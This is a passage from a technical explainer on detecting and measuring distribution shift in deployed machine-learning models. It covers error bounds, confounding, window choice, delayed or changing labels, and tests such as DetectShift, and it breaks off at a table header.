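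*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (2026) gives a more general version for models trained on a weighted history of past periods. It isolates a "drift error" that depends only on the distributions and the weights, not on the sample or the type of model. Under squared loss, this error is at most a constant times the weighted average distance between each past period's best predictor and the next period's. These distances are all zero if P(Y|X) has never changed. The constant is large when the weighted history contains few of the inputs that were common in some period.

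A retrained model can also be wrong because old cases outnumber new ones. Suppose P(Y=1) in group B was 0.6 for nine years and 0 in the tenth, with the same number of cases each year. The pooled rate is 0.54, so a model retrained on all ten years still predicts 1 for B and is wrong about every current case in that group.

### A bound with one term for each shift

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved an upper limit on a model's error on new data. In the notation used here, it is

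ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + d(P_old(X), P_new(X)) + min{E_old|f_old(X) − f_new(X)|, E_new|f_old(X) − f_new(X)|}

The labels are 0 or 1, and f_old(x) and f_new(x) are the probabilities that x has label 1. The error ε is the average gap between h(x) and the corresponding probability. If the model predicts only 0 or 1, ε is the ordinary error rate.

The term d measures covariate shift. For any two predictors of the type under consideration, the share of inputs on which their outputs differ by more than a given threshold may change between the periods. d is the largest such change over all pairs of predictors and all thresholds. Estimating it requires inputs but no labels. The last term measures concept shift as the average change in the probability of label 1 over either the old inputs or the new ones, whichever average is smaller.

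In the example with groups A and B, the bound for the change in labelling is 0.16 + 0 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28, which equals the true error. The bound for the change in mix is 0.16 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.56, twice the true error. The 0.4 is the fall in A's share, and it would be just as large if the newly common inputs were easy. If the mix moved entirely to A, for instance, the error would fall to 0.10, but the bound would rise to 0.36.

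A practitioner therefore cannot use the bound to determine how much accuracy a model has lost, or whether it has lost any. Comparing the sizes of the terms also does not show which shift did more harm. Estimating the concept-shift term requires current labels, and anyone with enough of them could measure the model's current error directly.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that f_old has no definite value for inputs that never occurred in the old data, so an average over such inputs could take almost any value. They propose matching each old input with nearby new ones and comparing the labels within each pair. Their measure gives a definite number and a new bound, but it can count a change in inputs as concept shift. For example, if the label always equals the input, and the inputs move from the range 0–1 to the range 1–2, it gives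 a concept shift of 1 although the labelling rule has not changed.

Zhao and colleagues also state the original theorem for any class of predictors, but a step in the proof works only if the class includes the labelling functions. If the class contains only constant predictions, any two of them either agree on both A and B or differ on both, so d is zero for any change in the mix. The bound then gives 0.16 for the mix change, below the true error of 0.28.

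### When the inputs drift gradually

In *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, Landers (2026) considers a fixed model whose inputs move continuously. The bound limits how much the risk r(t) varies over a deployment of length T:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(Xₜ)Ẋₜ‖² dt

Ẋₜ is the velocity of the inputs, and J is the slope of the model's output with respect to each input. Their product is the rate at which the drift changes the model's output. Slow drift in a direction where the output is steep can therefore do more harm than fast drift in a direction where it is flat.

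The proof starts from a general inequality: the variance of r(t) over the deployment is at most T/π² times the integral of the squared rate of change of r(t). If the risk in the A/B example rose steadily from 0.16 to 0.28, its standard deviation over time would be 0.035, and the inequality would give an upper bound of 0.038. Landers then assumes that the conditional risk changes at most β times as fast as the model's output.

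That assumption can fail under pure covariate shift. A completely flat model makes the same prediction for every input, but its risk still rises if the inputs move towards cases where that prediction is more often wrong. Landers adds a second term to the bound to cover this, and tests both versions in a simulation with one moving input and a fixed P(Y|X). The training method penalised steep slopes in the direction of drift. This almost eliminated the variation in risk when the label probability was the same for every input. When the label probability depended on the input, the simple bound failed in all 400 runs, while the bound with the extra term held in all of them.

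Landers also tested the training method on gas-sensor readings collected over three years. Landers trained the models on the first two of ten batches, used the next three to choose settings, and kept the last five for the final test.

| Model | Average loss | Variance of loss between batches | Accuracy, averaged over five gases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 2.15 | 0.65 | 58% |
| Flattened along the expected drift | 1.24 | 0.34 | 68% |
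| Flattened equally in every direction | 1.27 | 0.02 | 50% |

The model with the steadiest loss was the least accurate. The bound limits how much the risk varies, not how high it is, so a consistently bad model can easily satisfy it. The sensors are also a doubtful example of pure covariate shift. As a sensor ages, the same gas can produce a different reading, so a given reading can come to indicate a different gas. This changes P(Y|X), which the theorem assumes stays fixed.

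*Beyond Discrepancy* (2026) covers gradual change in both factors, for a model that is linear in its inputs. It compares the best predictor for a weighted history with the best one for the current period. The square root of the extra risk is at most a constant times

(2B·L_G + Γ·L_β) · Σᵢ wᵢ |t − i|^ν

L_G is how fast the inputs drift, and L_β is how fast the true coefficients drift. B limits the size of the coefficients, Γ limits the scale of the inputs, and wᵢ is the weight on data from period i. If ν = 1 and the weights add up to 1, the sum is the average age of the training data, so the limit grows with both the speed of the drift and the age of the data.

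The two kinds of drift affect the extra risk differently, although they look interchangeable in this formula. If the coefficients never change, the best predictor for any weighted history is also the best one today, so the extra risk is exactly zero. But the formula still gives a positive limit if the inputs have drifted.

### How an unrecorded variable produces concept shift

Suppose 20% of high-debt applicants with secure jobs default, compared with 60% of those with insecure jobs, and the bank does not record job security. If a quarter of high-debt applicants have insecure jobs, 30% of all high-debt applicants default. If a recession raises that share to three quarters, 50% default. The default rate within each job-security group is unchanged, but the bank sees more defaults among applicants with the same recorded information.

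In general, for an unrecorded variable U,

P(Y|X) = Σᵤ P(Y|X, U=u) P(U=u|X)

A change in the distribution of U can alter P(Y|X) even if P(Y|X,U) stays fixed. If the bank recorded job security, the same recession would be a covariate shift.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, consider how the effects of a change in the distribution of a variable U depend on the causal arrangement. If U affects only X, and X affects Y, the result is pure covariate shift. If U affects only Y, and Y affects X, the result is label shift. If U affects both X and Y directly, it is a hidden confounder, and a change in its distribution can alter P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all at once. This plausibly explains why real drift is so often mixed. U can also cause concept shift without being a confounder, if it affects the label in a way that the recorded inputs do not capture.

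A regression experiment by Reddy and colleagues shows that the recorded data can be misleading. They generated several datasets, which they call environments, each with a different average value of U. Y rose with X within every environment, but in a linear regression on the pooled data, Y fell as X rose. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

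The equations they use for a similar experiment, X = 0.3U + noise and Y = X − 2U + noise, show where the reversal comes from. Suppose U is −2 throughout the first period and 2 throughout the second, and the noise in X has a variance of 0.64. Within each period, Y rises by 1 on average when X rises by 1. But the second period has higher values of X and much lower values of Y, so a regression on the pooled data has a slope of −1.4. If U then rises to 4, the average Y is −6.8, but the pooled regression predicts about −1.7 at the average X.

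Adding the average of X in each period as a second input solves the problem in this simple case. That average is 0.3U, which determines U exactly, so the regression can recover the correct slope of 1. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, similar summaries of each environment also restored the correct direction. Recorded variables that reflected U improved the predictions further.

### Should a model use only invariant features?

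One response to drift is to look for invariant features, which behave the same way in every environment. "Invariant" can mean that the distribution of the features stays the same, or that their relationship with the label does.

A predictor can fail on new data even when the input distributions match. Zhao and colleagues give an example with old inputs between −1 and 0 and new inputs between 1 and 2. A single rule, which assigns label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5, is correct for both. Shifting each range to run from 0 to 1 makes the distributions match exactly, but the old labels are then 1 above the midpoint and the new ones are 1 below it. A predictor with no errors on the old data is therefore wrong about every new case. The transformation turns a covariate shift into a concept shift by removing the information that distinguished the two periods.

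The researchers also trained networks to recognise digits from one dataset while making its features indistinguishable from those of a second. Accuracy on the second dataset rose within ten iterations and then gradually declined, even as accuracy on the training data kept improving. They attribute the decline to differences between the datasets in how common each digit was.

Reddy and colleagues argue against relying only on features with a stable relationship to the label. Their argument starts from an identity in information theory, where E is the environment:

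I(X;Y) = I(Y;E) + I(X;Y|E) − I(Y;E|X)

In the pooled data, the information that the inputs carry about the label equals the variation in label frequencies between environments, plus the information the inputs carry about the label within each environment, minus the concept shift. Discarding unstable features reduces concept shift but can also remove information that is useful within each environment. Some researchers conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment.

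They also make the stronger claim that the label-frequency and concept-shift terms cancel out under hidden confounding. This is not true in general. Their proof combines two inequalities that can both hold only when the terms are equal. The original identity is correct, but information within each environment helps only if the model can tell which environment it is in.

Their experiments on public datasets give some support to the practical advice. The table shows average accuracy (%) in new environments for three methods: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; a standard neural network; and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

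| Method | Causal variables only | Causal and arguably causal variables | All variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

For XGBoost and the neural network, nearly all the gain came from variables that may well be causes of the label. Adding the remaining variables raised XGBoost's accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the neural network's by 0.5. This is stronger evidence against using an overly strict list of causes than for including every variable. IRM's poor results are only weak evidence against invariance, because in a later experiment with more careful tuning, its accuracy on three of five datasets was identical across random seeds, which suggests that it was predicting the same class for everyone.

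The experiments also do not establish that hidden confounding is responsible. Reddy and colleagues cite the presence of every type of shift in their data as evidence, but other causes could produce the same pattern. Most of their concept shift estimates are also close to 2, which is impossible for a two-valued label because it carries at most one bit of information.

The case for invariance is strongest when an unstable relationship could reverse without warning. In Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour is wrong 10% of the time when 90% of the colours match the labels, and 90% of the time when the match reverses. One that uses only shape is wrong 25% of the time in both cases, because of random label noise. Using colour helps as long as the old relationship holds or the input shows that it has changed. Otherwise, the colour classifier is 15 points more accurate than the shape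 classifier on the old data but risks being 65 points less accurate later.

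## Choosing the periods to compare

The invented examples specified the reference period and the current period, but with real data an analyst has to decide where each one starts and ends. A poor choice can hide real drift or create the appearance of drift, and any statistical test run on the two periods will have the same problem.

### Fixed, sliding and cumulative windows

A window is a stretch of consecutive data that an analyst treats as one sample. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, describes two ways to choose the data to compare with each new window. A fixed reference is the same early stretch of data every time, while a sliding reference is the stretch just before the new window.

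Suppose a bank's default rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. A sliding reference, which compares each month with the one before, shows a gap of only 0.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. A fixed reference shows a gap of 2.4 points after a year. A sliding reference is more useful for dating an abrupt change. For a model that nobody retrains, the obvious fixed reference is its training period. A cumulative window starts at a fixed date and keeps growing. It suits retraining on all past data, but old cases can far outnumber new ones.

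Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, show how much the comparison depends on where the record is cut. In their example, the mean of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 rises steadily from 0 to 10. If an analyst cuts the record in half, the means of the two halves differ by only about 5, and each half has a standard deviation of about 1.7 because it mixes many positions of the curve. A cut near one end describes the curve well at that end, but the longer period mixes even more positions.

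Whether loans from 2013 and 2016 have the same distribution is a definite question. Some researchers conclude that drift detection is ill-posed, because an alarm depends on the windows and may not reflect a change in the underlying process. That conclusion is too strong for two named periods, but the dependence on windows is a good reason to report the dates with every result. When drift is gradual, it also helps to compare two short windows far apart instead of two halves of the record.

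### How long a window should be

A longer window contains more cases but reaches further into the past. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) bounds the error of a window's average loss, as an estimate of the model's current expected loss, by the sum of two terms. The first is the largest gap between the model's expected loss now and in any period in the window. The second is sampling error, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases.

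For example, suppose a model's error rate has risen by one percentage point a month to 20%, and 100 labelled cases arrive each month.

| Window | Sampling error (points) | Average too low by (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Latest 3 months | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Latest 12 months | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The best window length depends on the speed of the drift, which nobody knows in advance, so Han and colleagues choose it from the data. Their method compares the average over each window with the averages over all shorter ones, and counts any gap too large to be sampling noise as drift inside the window. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of apparent drift and noise. They prove that the resulting error is within a logarithmic factor of the lowest value their error bound takes for any window.

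Monitoring windows that contain too few cases can cause false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports tests of the population stability index, a popular measure of the difference between two histograms, on data with no drift. The index raised an alarm on nearly all 30 days when each day's batch had fewer than 200 cases. Long windows delay detection. In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024), researchers took the declaration of a state of emergency as the start of drift. Their monitor, which used 30-day windows, missed the drift in 27 of 479 windows counted from that date, but in none of 449 when counting began 30 days later. The early windows still contained scans from before the change.

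Rare classes need longer windows. If a class makes up a share p of cases, the chance that a window of W cases contains none of them is (1 − p)^W, as Prati and de Faria (2026) note in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*. For a class with a share of 1%, a window needs 299 cases to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently. In a simulation where classes with a share of about 8% arrived in bursts, 58% of 60-case windows had no example of the class, although the formula gives under 1%.

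### Matching seasons and holding out data

Comparing December with the previous June mixes drift with seasonal effects. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Seasonal false alarms in customer churn and decline early-warning systems*, studied a common rule that labels a business customer as declining if its activity over the next six months falls below a set fraction of its activity over the previous six. A customer whose trade peaks every summer can meet this condition every autumn. In the company data they used, the share of customers labelled as declining ranged from 2.4% for labels dated April to 9.3% for labels dated October. An analyst comparing those months could easily diagnose label shift or concept shift.

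When Islam and Mohammed compared the six months with the same months a year earlier, 37–69% of the declines in three public datasets disappeared. Some of those declines may have been real. The year-on-year comparison needs more history, and it can miss a decline that has since levelled off. It is also slow to flag a fast-growing customer, whose activity can slump and still exceed last year's. Full-year windows also avoid the seasonal problem, but react more slowly. For daily cycles, *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (2019) suggests using the same hours on several previous days as the reference.

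The reference score must also come from cases the model did not train on. Suppose a model correctly classifies 97% of its training loans, 90% of other loans from the same period and 88% of current loans. Drift explains at most 2 points of the 9-point fall from the training score to the current one. The other 7 points come from overfitting, which was there from the start.

### The temporal drift matrix

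A temporal drift matrix collects many such comparisons. Entry (i, j) is the performance on period j of a model trained on all data through period i. Holzinger and Colletti built these matrices for three datasets. They trained on 70% of each period and held out 30%, so diagonal entries (j = i) measure performance on unseen cases from the latest training period. Entries with j > i measure performance on later periods. Decay is the average diagonal score minus the average score on later periods, with the sign reversed for error measures, so positive decay means the model does worse on later data.

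| Dataset | Task | Periods | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook: 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, 1905–2013 | Classify the person as male or female | 104 years | Accuracy |
| Amazon Reviews: 300,000 reviews, 2014–2023 | Predict the star rating from the text | 20 half-years | Squared error, with each rating weighted equally |
| arXiv: titles and abstracts of scientific papers, 2000–2025 | Assign papers to seven subject categories | 26 years | AUC, the chance that a paper in a category outscores one outside it |

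The portrait experiments used four kinds of network, each in three sizes. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) have no built-in spatial structure, convolutional networks (CNNs) and residual networks detect local patterns anywhere in an image, and vision transformers learn which patches of an image to relate. The experiments also used nine frozen encoders, which others had already trained on large image collections, with only a final layer trained on the portraits. The text models ranged from a simple network that ignores word order to convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks, and also included frozen encoders.

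| Dataset and model | Latest training period | Later periods | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook, large CNN | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 |
| Yearbook, small MLP | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 |
| Yearbook, frozen DINOv3 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| Amazon, small transformer | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Amazon, medium recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Amazon, frozen DeBERTa | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| arXiv, medium transformer | 97.9% | 95.1% | 2.8 |
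| arXiv, frozen ELECTRA | 91.7% | 84.4% | 7.3 |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the networks that fit their own period best rely on details that soon go out of date, and advise against choosing a model on its initial accuracy alone. Yearbook and Amazon broadly fit this pattern. On arXiv, all the networks trained for the task started within about a point of each other and lost a similar amount. But a model with high decay can still perform best in later periods. On Yearbook, the large CNN had one of the highest decays but the best average future accuracy of the 21 models. On Amazon, the small transformer had the lowest future error despite decaying more than most.

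Decay also depends on how the averages are calculated. In the Yearbook matrix, the model trained only on 1905 contributes 103 future entries, while the one trained up to 2012 contributes one. The future average therefore gives extra weight to models trained on little data. Decay also depends on how difficult each period is. The large CNN trained up to 1978 scored 85.9% on that year and 91.4% on later years, a negative decay. The same model produced both scores, so the portraits from 1978 were probably harder to classify.

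Decay also does not show which factor changed. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the old model's row of the matrix is the same whether the mix of groups changes or the labelling of B changes. Holzinger and Colletti call their analysis descriptive and say it does not isolate the cues responsible.

### Outdated models and harder data

The diagonal holds a further clue, because it shows how well a newly trained model does. In the A/B example, retraining leaves accuracy at 72% after the change in mix but raises it to 92% after the change in labelling. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, turn this comparison into a set of metrics. Their Temporal Transfer Ratio is

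g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ),

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained at time t. They cap the ratio at 1. It is 1 for the change in mix and about 0.78 for the change in labelling.

Three other metrics build on the same table of accuracies:

- The Temporal Adaptation Score divides the old model's average accuracy over the next few periods by the average accuracy of models trained in those periods.
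- The Stability Horizon is the furthest period ahead at which the transfer ratio still reaches a chosen level.
- The Drift Horizon is the time until the old model's accumulated changes in accuracy, less a small allowance for noise, pass a chosen threshold.

On Yearbook, one method was 99% accurate around 1970 but 77% accurate on the following years. Its adaptation score was about 90%, which implies that newly trained models would have averaged about 86% on those years. So roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder portraits and 9 from an outdated model.

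These metrics measure how much accuracy retraining could recover, not whether P(X) or P(Y|X) changed. A straight line fitted to a curve benefits from refitting after pure covariate shift, while a concept shift that only makes labels noisier can leave the transfer ratio at 1.

The ratio can also make a method that learns poorly from new data look good. On a set of satellite images, Synaptic Intelligence had a higher adaptation score than ordinary fine-tuning (80% against 76%), although its accuracy was slightly lower on both current and future images. The Drift Horizon uses raw accuracy, so harder data can trigger it, and so can an improvement in accuracy. Iovine and colleagues report drift horizons of about six years for most methods and suggest a common limit to adaptation. But they observed only six years ahead and recorded a horizon of 7 whenever a model did not cross the threshold in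 that time. Fine-tuning has a 7 for eight of its ten starting years, so its average mostly reflects the length of the study.

### Labels that arrive late or never

All these metrics need reliable labels from every period. If the delay is unrelated to the outcome and the prediction, late labels only make an estimate out of date, as Prati and de Faria explain. With loans, the delay depends on the outcome, because defaults become known sooner than repayments. Suppose 10% of borrowers with 24-month loans default, half of them in the first year, and nobody repays early. After a year, every known outcome is a default, so the default rate appears to be 100% if the bank counts only known outcomes, and 5% if it counts unresolved loans as repaid. Either mistake looks like concept shift. To check for this, an analyst can give both periods the same follow-up, for instance by counting defaults within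 12 months among loans that are at least 12 months old.

Other labels never arrive. Lending data contain outcomes only for approved loans, as Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. If the bank tightens its rules, risky applicants disappear from the labelled data, which looks like covariate shift even though the same people are applying. If loan officers also rely on unrecorded impressions, the approved applicants can differ from earlier ones with identical records, which looks like concept shift.

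An analyst can check for the first problem by comparing the labelled cases with all cases in each period. Checking for the second requires labels for a random sample of the cases that normally go unlabelled. For a bank, this means lending to some applicants it would otherwise refuse. Prati and de Faria also tried filling in missing labels with the model's own calibrated probabilities. This recovered recall (the share of a class that the model finds) in some real datasets but only partly corrected other measures. Without a random sample, nobody can verify such estimates for the refused group.

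### Labels that change their meaning

In October 2015, the United States replaced its diagnosis codes, ICD-9-CM, with the much more detailed ICD-10-CM. *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined insurance claims from before and after the switch, covering more than 18 million people. The rate of heart attacks rose by 131.5% under one system for grouping the codes but did not change meaningfully under another. The first system had begun to count a further type of heart attack in 2015, which the second had always included.

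When such a category is the label, the new definition looks like concept shift because similar patients now receive a different label. When it is an input, the change looks like covariate shift, and it can also alter P(Y|X) because the category now describes a different group of patients. In Ellis and colleagues' study, the jump coincided with a known change in coding, the insured population stayed stable, and a second definition of the same disease showed no jump. An analyst can check for the same signs in other data and, if the original records survive, label a sample under both definitions.

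Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a model on patients up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its performance declined gradually, then dropped sharply between October and December 2015, even though they had already translated the old codes into the new system. The codes defined both the inputs and the outcomes, so we cannot tell from the timing alone which of the two caused the drop.

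Laboratory values give a more stable definition of some diseases. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports that predicted risks drifted away from observed rates for delirium and sepsis, which the researchers had identified from discharge codes. They suspected that the codes were responsible, since their labels for acute kidney injury came from laboratory values, but they did not test this explanation.

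### Outcomes that the predictions change

A hospital may use a model to find patients who are likely to be readmitted, then give them extra care. Suppose the model correctly gives a group a 40% risk and the care halves it. The hospital then observes 20% readmissions, so the model appears to be wrong even though its prediction was right without the extra care. This is concept shift, because the same recorded inputs now go with a lower risk, but it could be mistaken for a change in the patients themselves. If the hospital retrains the model on the new outcomes, the model could label these patients low-risk, and they could lose the care that protects them. Acting on a prediction can also help make it true, as when a bank charges risky borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default.

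To check, the hospital can record who received the extra care and, where ethical, withhold it from a random subset of high-risk patients. If about 40% of those patients are still readmitted, the underlying risk has not changed.

Predictions can change the inputs too. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a triage system that alters when and how patients arrive, which is covariate shift. Ordinary drift detectors cannot tell whether the predictions or something else caused the shift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that overrides the model's predictions. The test divides a feature into ranges, assigns each range a prediction, and swaps the predictions at regular intervals. If cases in a range become more common whenever it receives a particular prediction, that prediction is probably causing the increase.

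In simulations, longer intervals made the effect easier to detect. The test also raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs that had no such effect, although its nominal significance level was 1%. Its larger drawback is that it deliberately gives some people arbitrary predictions, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but rarely for medical care. Applying the test to only a fraction of cases reduces the harm but makes the effect harder to detect.

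## Testing and measuring which part changed

Once the two periods are fixed, an analyst can test whether P(X) changed and whether P(Y|X) changed, and measure how large each change was. Current inputs usually arrive long before their labels, so an early check can use only the inputs.

### What unlabelled data can show

A two-sample test estimates how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. For a single number such as income, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For many features at once, a domain classifier is often more practical. The analyst pools inputs from both periods, trains the classifier on half of them to guess the period, and measures its accuracy on the other half. The analyst then shuffles the period labels of the held-out cases many times.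 The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an accuracy at least as high as the original.

In the invented loan figures, pure covariate shift raises the high-debt share of applicants from 20% to 50%. The best domain classifier assigns high-debt applicants to the current period and low-debt applicants to the reference period. It correctly classifies 50% of current cases and 80% of reference cases, or 65% overall if the periods are equally large.

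A low p-value is evidence that P(X) changed, but the change may be small. With 100,000 applications in each period, a rise in the high-debt share from 20% to 20.5% gives a p-value of about 0.005, although few lenders would care about a rise that small.

### Why concept shift needs labels or an assumption

Take the current inputs and attach any labelling rule q(y|x) to them:

P_cur(x, y) = P_cur(x) · q(y|x)

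Σ_y P_cur(x, y) = P_cur(x), whatever q is

The inputs have the same distribution under every candidate q for the new P(Y|X), including the old P(Y|X) and its exact opposite, so more unlabelled data cannot help to choose between them. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes this point for drift that leaves P(X) fixed, but the argument also holds when P(X) changes. The same argument applies to monitors that track a model's predictions or confidence scores, because these are functions of the inputs.

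An assumption about what changed can take the place of labels, but different assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose the bank sees the high-debt share rise from 20% to 23.3% and has no outcomes yet. If it assumes pure covariate shift, the old default rates of 5% and 30% imply an overall rate of 10.8%. If it assumes label shift, the share of applicants with high debt stays at 60% among defaulters and 15.6% among those who repay, so the rise to 23.3% implies an overall default rate of 17.5%.

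### Testing the labelling while the inputs move

Let E be the period that a case comes from. If there is no concept shift, Y is independent of E given X, which means that once the analyst knows what is in an application, its year doesn't help predict default. With only two debt levels, the analyst can test this by comparing default rates across periods within each level and combining the results. With exact incomes, hardly any two applicants have the same value, so the analyst can't make this comparison directly.

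Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this difficulty has no general solution. If X is continuous and a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every distribution without concept shift, then it also detects any concept shift at most 5% of the time, however large the shift and the sample. Their theorem covers conditional independence testing in general, which they point out includes comparing two conditional distributions.

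A test that has to allow for every possible rule linking income to default cannot distinguish real concept shift from some changes in income alone. Suppose every income in the reference period had an even digit in the tenth decimal place, every current income had an odd one, and the default rate was higher when that digit was odd. The same rule would link income to default in both periods, so there would be no concept shift, but the data would look exactly as if the default rate had risen at every income. Dismissing such artificial cases is reasonable, but it is an assumption.

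Tests for a change in P(X) do not have this problem, because shuffling the period labels controls false alarms without any assumption about the distribution. A test for concept shift needs some assumption, such as that default rates vary smoothly with income. The theorem also does not apply when X takes only a few values, but sorting applicants into bands to meet that condition can hide a change in inputs. For example, a "high debt" band might contain moderate debtors, who default 20% of the time, and heavy debtors, who default 40% of the time. If the share of heavy debtors rises from 50% to 80%, the band's default rate rises from 30% to 36%. A test on the bands would report concept shift, even though P(Y|X) for the exact debts did not change.

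Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. Applied to drift, it needs a domain classifier and a model that predicts the label from the inputs. The analyst checks whether the two models' errors are correlated. If defaults exceed the predictions mainly among current cases, P(Y|X) has probably changed. In large samples, the test keeps false alarms under control if the product of the models' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. The test can miss changes that cancel out. If the default rate rises by 5 percentage points for half of the applicants and falls by 5 for the other half, while the distribution of inputs stays the same, the average correlation is zero.

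### DetectShift

Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, developed a set of tests called DetectShift, which covers changes in P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X), P(X|Y) and the joint distribution. All five use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each current case, one takes the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under the current distribution than under the reference distribution, then averages over the current cases. The result is zero only if the distributions are identical. KL divergence splits exactly along both factorisations:

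KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

The procedure uses this to avoid estimating the conditional terms directly.

1. Pool labelled cases from both periods and divide them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Train one domain classifier on inputs and labels together and another on inputs alone. For the labels alone, a count of each class is enough.
3. Turn a classifier's probability p that a case is current into a density ratio, (n_ref/n_cur) · p/(1 − p), where n_ref and n_cur are the numbers of training cases from each period.
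4. Average the logarithm of this ratio over the current test cases. This gives KL(X,Y) and KL(X).
5. Subtract to get the conditional terms: KL(Y|X) = KL(X,Y) − KL(X), and KL(X|Y) = KL(X,Y) − KL(Y).

To get a p-value, DetectShift recomputes each statistic on B artificial datasets without the shift in question. The p-value is (1 + the number of artificial values at least as large as the real one)/(B + 1). The artificial data depend on the test:

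- For P(X), P(Y) and the joint distribution, the procedure shuffles the period labels among all test cases.
- For P(X|Y), it shuffles them within each class, which preserves the class frequencies of each period.
- For P(Y|X), it fits a model of the label given the inputs on training cases from both periods. It then replaces the labels of the current test cases with random draws from that model.

Shuffling guarantees the chosen false-alarm rate if the classes are discrete. The test for P(Y|X) has a weaker guarantee, as Shah and Peters's theorem would suggest. Its false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus the total variation distance between the distributions of the model's labels and the true labels over the whole test sample. Small errors in the model therefore matter more as the sample grows. If the true default rate is 10% and the model estimates 11%, the limit rises from 5% to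 about 18% with 100 current test cases, and to almost 70% with 3,000. The actual rate may be much lower, but a limit that high is of little use.

In simulations with 2,500 test cases from each period, Maia Polo and colleagues increased each shift separately. Each test raised an alarm about 5% of the time when its own shift was absent, and nearly always when the shift was large. In a comparison with other methods, DetectShift was about as powerful as standard tests for changes in P(X) and P(Y), and clearly more powerful for changes in the two conditional distributions. However, these simulations were easy for the P(Y|X) test. In the first set, the label was a linear function of the input plus normal noise, and the researchers fitted a model of the same form. In the comparison, they supplied the true P(Y|X) for data without concept shift. Neither experiment measured how often the test raises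 false alarms when the model is wrong.

Further tests of DetectShift used harder data from two image collections and a set of Amazon food reviews, split so that the class frequencies differed but P(X|Y) did not. DetectShift correctly found no change in P(X|Y) and detected all the other changes, including the change in P(Y|X) that the rival tests missed.

Another experiment used monthly credit records from Brazil from August 2019 to May 2020, with 20,000 people per month and five inputs. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the next three months. KL(X) and KL(X,Y) rose together at first. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, they differed by a growing amount, which by the formula above is KL(Y|X). Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that longer payment terms and lower interest rates may have caused this difference, but call this speculation.

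Their experiment with handwritten digits shows why negative results need caution. The researchers mixed a growing share of digits from a second collection, USPS, into MNIST. The tests found changes in P(X) but not in P(Y|X), and the researchers concluded that correcting for the inputs should be enough. However, each mixture had only about 310 test images, too few to rule out a modest change in labelling. The method also assumes that every current case could have occurred in the reference period. If some could not, the true KL divergence is infinite, but the estimate will still be finite.

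Current labels are often scarce, so the researchers suggest replacing the inputs with a single number, the output of the inputs-only domain classifier, before adding the label. This weakens the test under pure concept shift, because the ideal output is then the same for every input and the test can detect only a change in the overall class frequencies.

### Measuring the size of each change

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, measure drift by how much a case reveals about the period it came from:

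I(X,Y; E) = I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X)

Here I is mutual information, in bits. The first term on the right is the covariate shift. The second is the concept shift, which is the information the label adds about the period once the inputs are known. The split is exact. Reddy and colleagues use the same quantities in their work on hidden confounding.

Webb, Lee and colleagues use total variation distance instead in *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017). To measure change in P(Y|X), they calculate the distance between the old and new label probabilities at each input, then average these distances, weighting each input by its mean frequency over the two periods.

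The table shows three measures applied to the invented loan figures, with periods of equal size. Each cell gives the change in inputs, then the change in labelling.

| Kind of change | KL divergence (natural logarithms) | Mutual information (bits) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
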